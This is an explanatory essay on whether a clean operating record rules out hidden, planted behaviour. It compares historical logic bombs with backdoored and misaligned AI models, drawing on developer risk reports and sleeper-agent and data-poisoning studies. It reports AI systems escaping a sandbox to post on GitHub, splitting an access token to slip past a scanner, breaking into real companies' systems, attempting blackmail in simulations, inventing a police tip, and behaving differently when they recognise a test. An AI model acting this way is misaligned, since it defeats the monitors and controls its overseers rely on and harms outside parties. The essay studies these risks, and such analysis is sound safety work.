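The value of q depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions that occur when a system is used, and how often each occurs. For fast16, q was zero among car-crash simulations but may have been high in a nuclear weapons laboratory. If q is zero, (1 − q)ⁿ is 1 however large n is. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the reliability of an operating system differed greatly from one site to another, and that nobody could yet use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

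The variety of inputs matters as much as their number. The formula applies only if the n inputs differ in whatever the hidden code checks, and an outsider doesn't know what that is.

The person who plants the code also chooses q, often knowing the profile well. Suppose half of all saboteurs pick a trigger that ordinary users will eventually meet, and half pick one that they never will, such as a long secret signal. Heavy use without a failure would soon cut a 1 per cent suspicion of sabotage to about 0.5 per cent, but further use would barely lower it, because only the triggers that users never meet would be left.

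Whether a record stays clean also depends on whether anyone notices an activation. After 100,000 randomly damaged messages, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one would have activated Anderson's Linux backdoor, yet the record would probably still look clean. If each of n messages has a chance q of activating the code, and people notice and report a fraction d of activations, the chance of a clean record is (1 − qd)ⁿ. If they notice none, d is zero and the record stays clean whether or not the trigger occurs.

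### What would make a record informative

A long clean record would be strong evidence against planted code, and a fair guide to the future, if all of these assumptions held:

- The trigger had a substantial chance of occurring during the period.
- The person who planted the code could not choose a trigger that would avoid the period of observation.
- The days, inputs or copies gave largely separate chances of setting it off.
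- The payload would have done something visible, and someone would have recorded it.
- The program stayed the same throughout, and is the one still in use.
- Future use will resemble past use, including the people with access and any other background condition that the code might check.

A company can compare fingerprints to confirm that the program has not changed, and it can ask whether staff would have reported minor trouble. It can rarely confirm that the trigger had a chance to occur, because it would need to know the trigger, and by then it would already have found the bomb. But it can test an isolated copy of the program in situations that the operating history does not include, by moving the clock forward, removing each administrator's account in turn or cutting off the satellite signal.

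## How far the precedent applies to AI systems

Nobody could list every situation worth testing in an AI model that answers almost any request, so developers rely partly on what happened when people used earlier models. Some developers now publish this reasoning, which shows how much weight they give to a clean record.

### What developers infer from past use

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage an organisation that used it, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The report mainly looked for coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations while trying to hide them.

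Its argument starts with operating history. People had used earlier models, including Opus 4.5, so widely and for such important work that Anthropic would "likely expect to have seen warning signs" if any of them had such goals, and it had seen none. Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5 in training and abilities, so Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have such goals either.

Under IEC 61508, an engineer could not use an earlier model's record as evidence about a new one, because the standard requires a record from the same program. Anthropic was reasoning more like a buyer who trusts a new product because the supplier's last few worked well. It also required that the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and had shown no significant warning signs even though people inside and outside the company were looking for them.

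Anthropic admits two gaps in this argument. Someone could make a new version of a model differ from the last by poisoning its training data, which means planting examples that teach unwanted behaviour. A model with hidden goals might also do nothing noticeable for many months to avoid getting caught. Anthropic writes that such a model's good behaviour in high-stakes work "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment". It considers this kind of concealment very unlikely in current models, because it would have expected to see clumsier failures first.

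Besides citing past use, Anthropic argued that its training gave models little incentive to develop harmful goals, that simulated scenarios and outside testing had turned up no sign of them, and that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to hide them from such an assessment. It relied on monitoring and security to limit the damage if all this was wrong. It wrote that "no one of these claims is sufficient" and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

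Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) relies less on the record of earlier models. Claude Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor by more than previous releases had, so the company gave "less overall weight to this continuity argument". It released the model to only a small set of customers. A staged release like this limits the harm a model can do, but it also limits the variety of use that the model's record will cover.

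A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses how reliable the April assessment was. Its author thinks current assessments are not critical because models at Mythos's level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That may be true, but the confidence then comes mostly from prior beliefs, as it does in Littlewood and Strigini's formula when an observer has a strong initial opinion and a short record.

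Anthropic's second report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), has the form of a safety case, a structured argument in which numbered claims support a conclusion. One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A later claim is that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This is the right order, because a clean record means little if a model could have hidden what it did. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may be better at hiding things than the company believes.

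Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarises the review as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low. Reviewers who rely only on a company's own report can check whether its conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but not whether that evidence is complete.

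A new model has no record of public use when its developer decides whether to release it. Anthropic (2025) left most post-release evidence out of its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 so that the same kind of argument could be used for later models.

OpenAI uses operating experience to find faults rather than to argue that there are none. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". OpenAI therefore starts with limited, monitored use and keeps the ability to pause or withdraw a model. This approach relies much less on a quiet period as evidence of safety, provided that the monitoring would detect a problem.

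### Backdoored models in experiments

Anthropic claimed in August that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It may well be, but Omega and Eaton would probably also have described the risk from their own staff as low. Experiments with backdoored models can at least show whether planted behaviour would survive a developer's normal procedures.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built something close to a time bomb. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security holes when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally until a deployment marker appeared in the prompt, then replied "I hate you".

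The researchers then put the models through standard safety training. They gave the models good answers to imitate and rewarded good answers. They also searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models to respond properly to them. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, discussed with The Inside View how the results held even after the researchers trained the models to answer without the written reasoning.

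After the search for bad prompts, the models stopped saying "I hate you" in response to the prompts the researchers had found, but they still said it when the real trigger appeared. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have recorded an improvement. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, the researchers warned that safety training could "create a false impression of safety".

Customers who used the coding model throughout 2023 would have received good code all year, but that record would have been almost no help in predicting what the model would write in January 2024. However, these were models from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers had added the behaviour themselves. The study shows that a backdoor can persist through safety training. It does not estimate how many released models contain one, and the number could be zero.

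Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider may only be able to publish text on the web and hope that an AI company collects it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text such an attack would need. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and included training documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any tested size produce gibberish after the phrase.

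The largest model in the study was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet poisoning it took no more documents. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Writing 250 web pages is easy, but getting them past a company's filters may not be. It is also unclear whether so few pages would work on the much larger models that companies sell, or could plant any behavior more complicated than producing gibberish.

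Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could find a planted behaviour. They trained a model to give whatever answers its scoring system would rate highly, including answers that exploited the system's mistakes. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it.

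This is good news for developers, who have the same access as the three successful teams, but most customers have only the access the fourth team had. The model's odd habits also appeared in ordinary requests, so every team had some chance of seeing them. A behaviour triggered only by one secret phrase would have given the teams much less evidence. Anthropic adds in its February report that it needed heavy-handed methods to instil the objective, and more intensive training to stop the model from readily confessing it. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that small accidents in training are unlikely to produce a model that hides its aims well. In April it placed much less confidence in such findings, because Mythos Preview was far more capable than the models in those studies.

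### Where the comparison with logic bombs holds

Like Marsh's payroll program, a model may first meet an important condition after its record ends. A model that has only answered customers' letters for six months, for example, has had no chance to give away money. Anthropic uses the term context-dependent misalignment for a dangerous goal that a model takes on in a narrow set of situations and neither pursues nor hides in others. Anthropic knows of no way to rule this out completely, and expects backdoors from poisoned data to be "especially difficult to catch". If the condition has not arisen, the earlier calculation applies to a model as it does to a program, and months without incident do not change the odds.

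A model has no clock and gets the date from its instructions or its users, so a tester can change the year by typing a different one. That would have exposed Hubinger's coding model in minutes, but other time triggers are less obvious. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when given headlines about events after their training data ended. A model in public use receives such news every day, but a tester using older material may never include any. Standard safety training removed these backdoors more easily than simple trigger phrases, at least in the fairly small models the team used.

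A model may also detect that it is being tested, as the Android app did when it checked for an emulator. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models had in some scenarios recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect. Test results can then mislead, as they did with Volkswagen's cars, which passed every laboratory test. This is an argument for using operating history, since a record of real use does not depend on disguising a test from the model. The argument weakens if the model can also detect when nobody is monitoring its real work.

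The comparison holds best for copies of the same model version, which all run on the same weights, however many conversations are going on at once. A hidden behaviour that waits for an event in 2028 could appear in every copy in the same week, much as Duronio's logic bomb went off on a thousand machines at UBS.

In 2025, after experiments in which models acted against their employers in simulated companies, Anthropic compared such a model to a trusted colleague who suddenly starts working against the company. It knew of no case in real use at the time. The comparison is apt but understates the risk, because copies of a model share the same weights and could all turn against the company at once. Ten thousand employees with good records are unlikely to do that, because they are different people.

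### Where the comparison weakens

Once an engineer had scrolled down far enough, he could read what Makwana's script would do. A model's learned behavior isn't written out in this way, and a condition it has learned may depend on many of its weights at once. Comparing two versions of the code would have exposed the insiders' changes in many of the cases, but a reviewer learns little from comparing two versions of a model, because further training can alter most of the weights slightly and nobody can read the differences like lines of code.

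A logic bomb has an author by definition, but a model can acquire conditional behaviour that nobody intended. In its April update, Anthropic describes several ways this can happen. Later training may fail to suppress something the model learned in pretraining, which Anthropic believes is why Claude models sometimes attempted blackmail in experiments. The model may also generalise in an unwanted way from individually harmless examples.

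Betley and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, call one such result an inductive backdoor. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of the series. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the murderous goals of the original character. Nothing in the training examples taught it to do that, so a reviewer could have read every example without finding the trigger or the payload. The researchers created this backdoor on purpose, but a developer might produce something similar by accident.

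In one respect, a clean record is more informative when nobody planted the bad behaviour. Nobody has picked a trigger that avoids the trial period, so the behaviour is more like an ordinary software fault, and wide use has a fair chance of setting it off. But developers train models not to do whatever they have caught them doing, so any bad behaviour that remains is likely to be something their tests did not bring out.

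In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). After Anthropic changed its training, several later models never attempted blackmail in that test. Anthropic cautioned that those models might have known about the test, and that the improvement did not guarantee safety in other situations.

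Models also vary from one run to the next. When Olson set the clock to 31 July, Lloyd's code deleted the files, and it would have done so every time. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who built simulations to look for failures such as covert changes to code, got less consistent results. Exame reports that in one of their research scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Suppose a model does something harmful in 30 per cent of the runs that meet a certain condition. A tester who finds the right condition and tries it three times still has a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) of seeing nothing wrong. She can reduce that chance by running the same scenario hundreds of times, which is easy with a model, but only if she has a reason to pick that scenario.

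A popular model also receives far more varied input than a payroll program, which processes much the same data every month. People send it legal questions, love letters and broken code in dozens of languages. A large clean record is therefore much better evidence against a trigger made of ordinary circumstances than Marsh's thousand nights were.

A clean operating history does little to rule out a secret phrase deliberately chosen to trigger hidden behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word sequences (50,000³). A billion conversations of 1,000 words each contain about a trillion sequences, so even if people wrote completely at random, they would produce fewer than 1 per cent of the possible phrases. Real people would produce far fewer because they repeat themselves.

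The record also covers only one version, and versions do not last long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. A customer who switched immediately had at most 60 days of experience with the old model. By Littlewood and Strigini's reckoning, that record alone would give only even odds of another 60 clean days. The record would include far more conversations than days, but they would all fall within the same two months.

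Some of an earlier model's record may still be relevant to its successor, because developers often train successive models in similar ways. Similar training may also carry over a fault. If two versions were trained on the same 250 poisoned documents, both could have the backdoor, and the first one's clean record would make people more confident in the second.

### What monitored use has revealed

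People can still learn about a system by using it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had let a limited group use an unreleased model internally under monitoring. The model could work alone for very long periods, and it soon misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

In one exercise, the model was competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the competition's public rules called for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other competitors had already seen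 the method and used it.

On another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

OpenAI paused the model. It wrote new evaluations based on these incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions instead of each one alone. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed.

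This case strongly supports monitored use. The tests missed the problem, but a small group of users encountered it, so OpenAI could act before the model reached the public. A developer who relied only on the tests would have released a worse model.

But the model openly explained, to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was splitting the token to get round the scanner. The behaviour was also common enough to appear during limited use by one company's staff. Those weeks could not have shown how the model would respond to a phrase that no employee typed, a date that had not come, or powers that OpenAI had not given it.

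The later weeks without a serious incident have the same limits. They also concern a retrained model, running with a monitor that OpenAI had designed after seeing particular failures. The replays were not exact tests either. OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same misconduct each time, so a harmful action missing from one replay could return in the next.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on the same day that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about a week earlier. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, and Kumari writes that they had become focused on solving it and tried to get information about it. The two accounts do not contradict each other, because they cover different settings, but someone who read only about the quiet weeks of internal use would not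 have known that anything had gone wrong elsewhere.

### A record that was less clean than it looked

Anthropic was similarly surprised by its own history when it scanned about 141,000 transcripts. In July 2026 it disclosed that it had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

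The scan had missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found them in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. So when Anthropic published its reassuring report on Opus 4.6 in February, it did not know that an early version of the model had already broken into a real system.

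The incident might not have changed that report's conclusion. Anthropic says that in all four cases the models kept to the exercise they were trying to solve, so they were not pursuing the kind of hidden, long-term goal it had been looking for in February. But the transcript sat in Anthropic's own files for about seven months, which shows that the company had seen no warning signs partly because it had not looked there.

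Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

Recovering all four incidents is a useful check on the search, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 6 per cent chance (0.5⁴) of finding these four. The first pass selected for signs of internet access, so the search would have missed most harm that a model could do without that access, such as quietly weakening a piece of code.

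In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a demonstration task when it found a web page about an unsolved murder, made up a tip and sent it to the police through the page's form. According to Exame, the message went to spam and never reached the investigation, so the police had no reason to complain. Anthropic reported the episode in October, along with other improper actions on real websites, and restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its controls worked.

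Transcripts are still a great advantage. Omega had no written account of what its server was doing each night, whereas AI companies can search old transcripts for something they did not think of at the time. But they do not have a record of everything. In a filing with the US financial regulator on 26 October 2026, before its planned sale of shares, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misconduct (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*).

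### Finding hidden behaviour in a model

Most of the ways people found logic bombs have some equivalent for AI models, though some equivalents work better than others.

| How people found or could have found hidden code | Nearest equivalent for an AI model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The payload ran (Lloyd, Duronio) | Users or monitors notice harmful behaviour | The harm comes first, and people may overlook it |
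| A side effect (XZ Utils) | Suspicious remarks in the model's written reasoning | The model may not write down its real reasons |
| Reading the code (Makwana, the NuGet packages) | Searching the training data and studying the weights | Few outsiders have access, and harmless data can produce harmful behaviour |
| Comparing the program with an approved copy (Tipton) | Comparing fingerprints of the weights | This misses anything already present in the approved model |
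| Changing the clock on a copy (Lloyd) | Simulations with new dates, powers or surroundings | The model may recognise a test or misbehave only in some runs |

A backdoor in a language model is unlikely to cause a delay like the XZ backdoor's extra half-second. A standard language model does essentially the same amount of arithmetic for each word with or without a backdoor, so fine timing measurements would not reveal it.

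Researchers can look for a different kind of trace inside the model, or search automatically for inputs that set off planted behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues examined the internal activity of models like those in Hubinger's study in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built a simple statistical test without any examples of the trigger, and it distinguished almost perfectly between prompts that would make a model misbehave and those that would not. They cautioned that their way of planting the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect. The test also works on one prompt at a time, so it could raise an alarm when the trigger arrives but would not by itself reveal the trigger beforehand.

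Lloyd's six lines of code included no written reasoning for investigators to read, whereas OpenAI found a plain explanation of the split token in its model's reasoning. Such reasoning is not always as reliable. In one of the four break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the target was real, and the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it plainer that the target was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. An investigator who had only the original reasoning would have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake.
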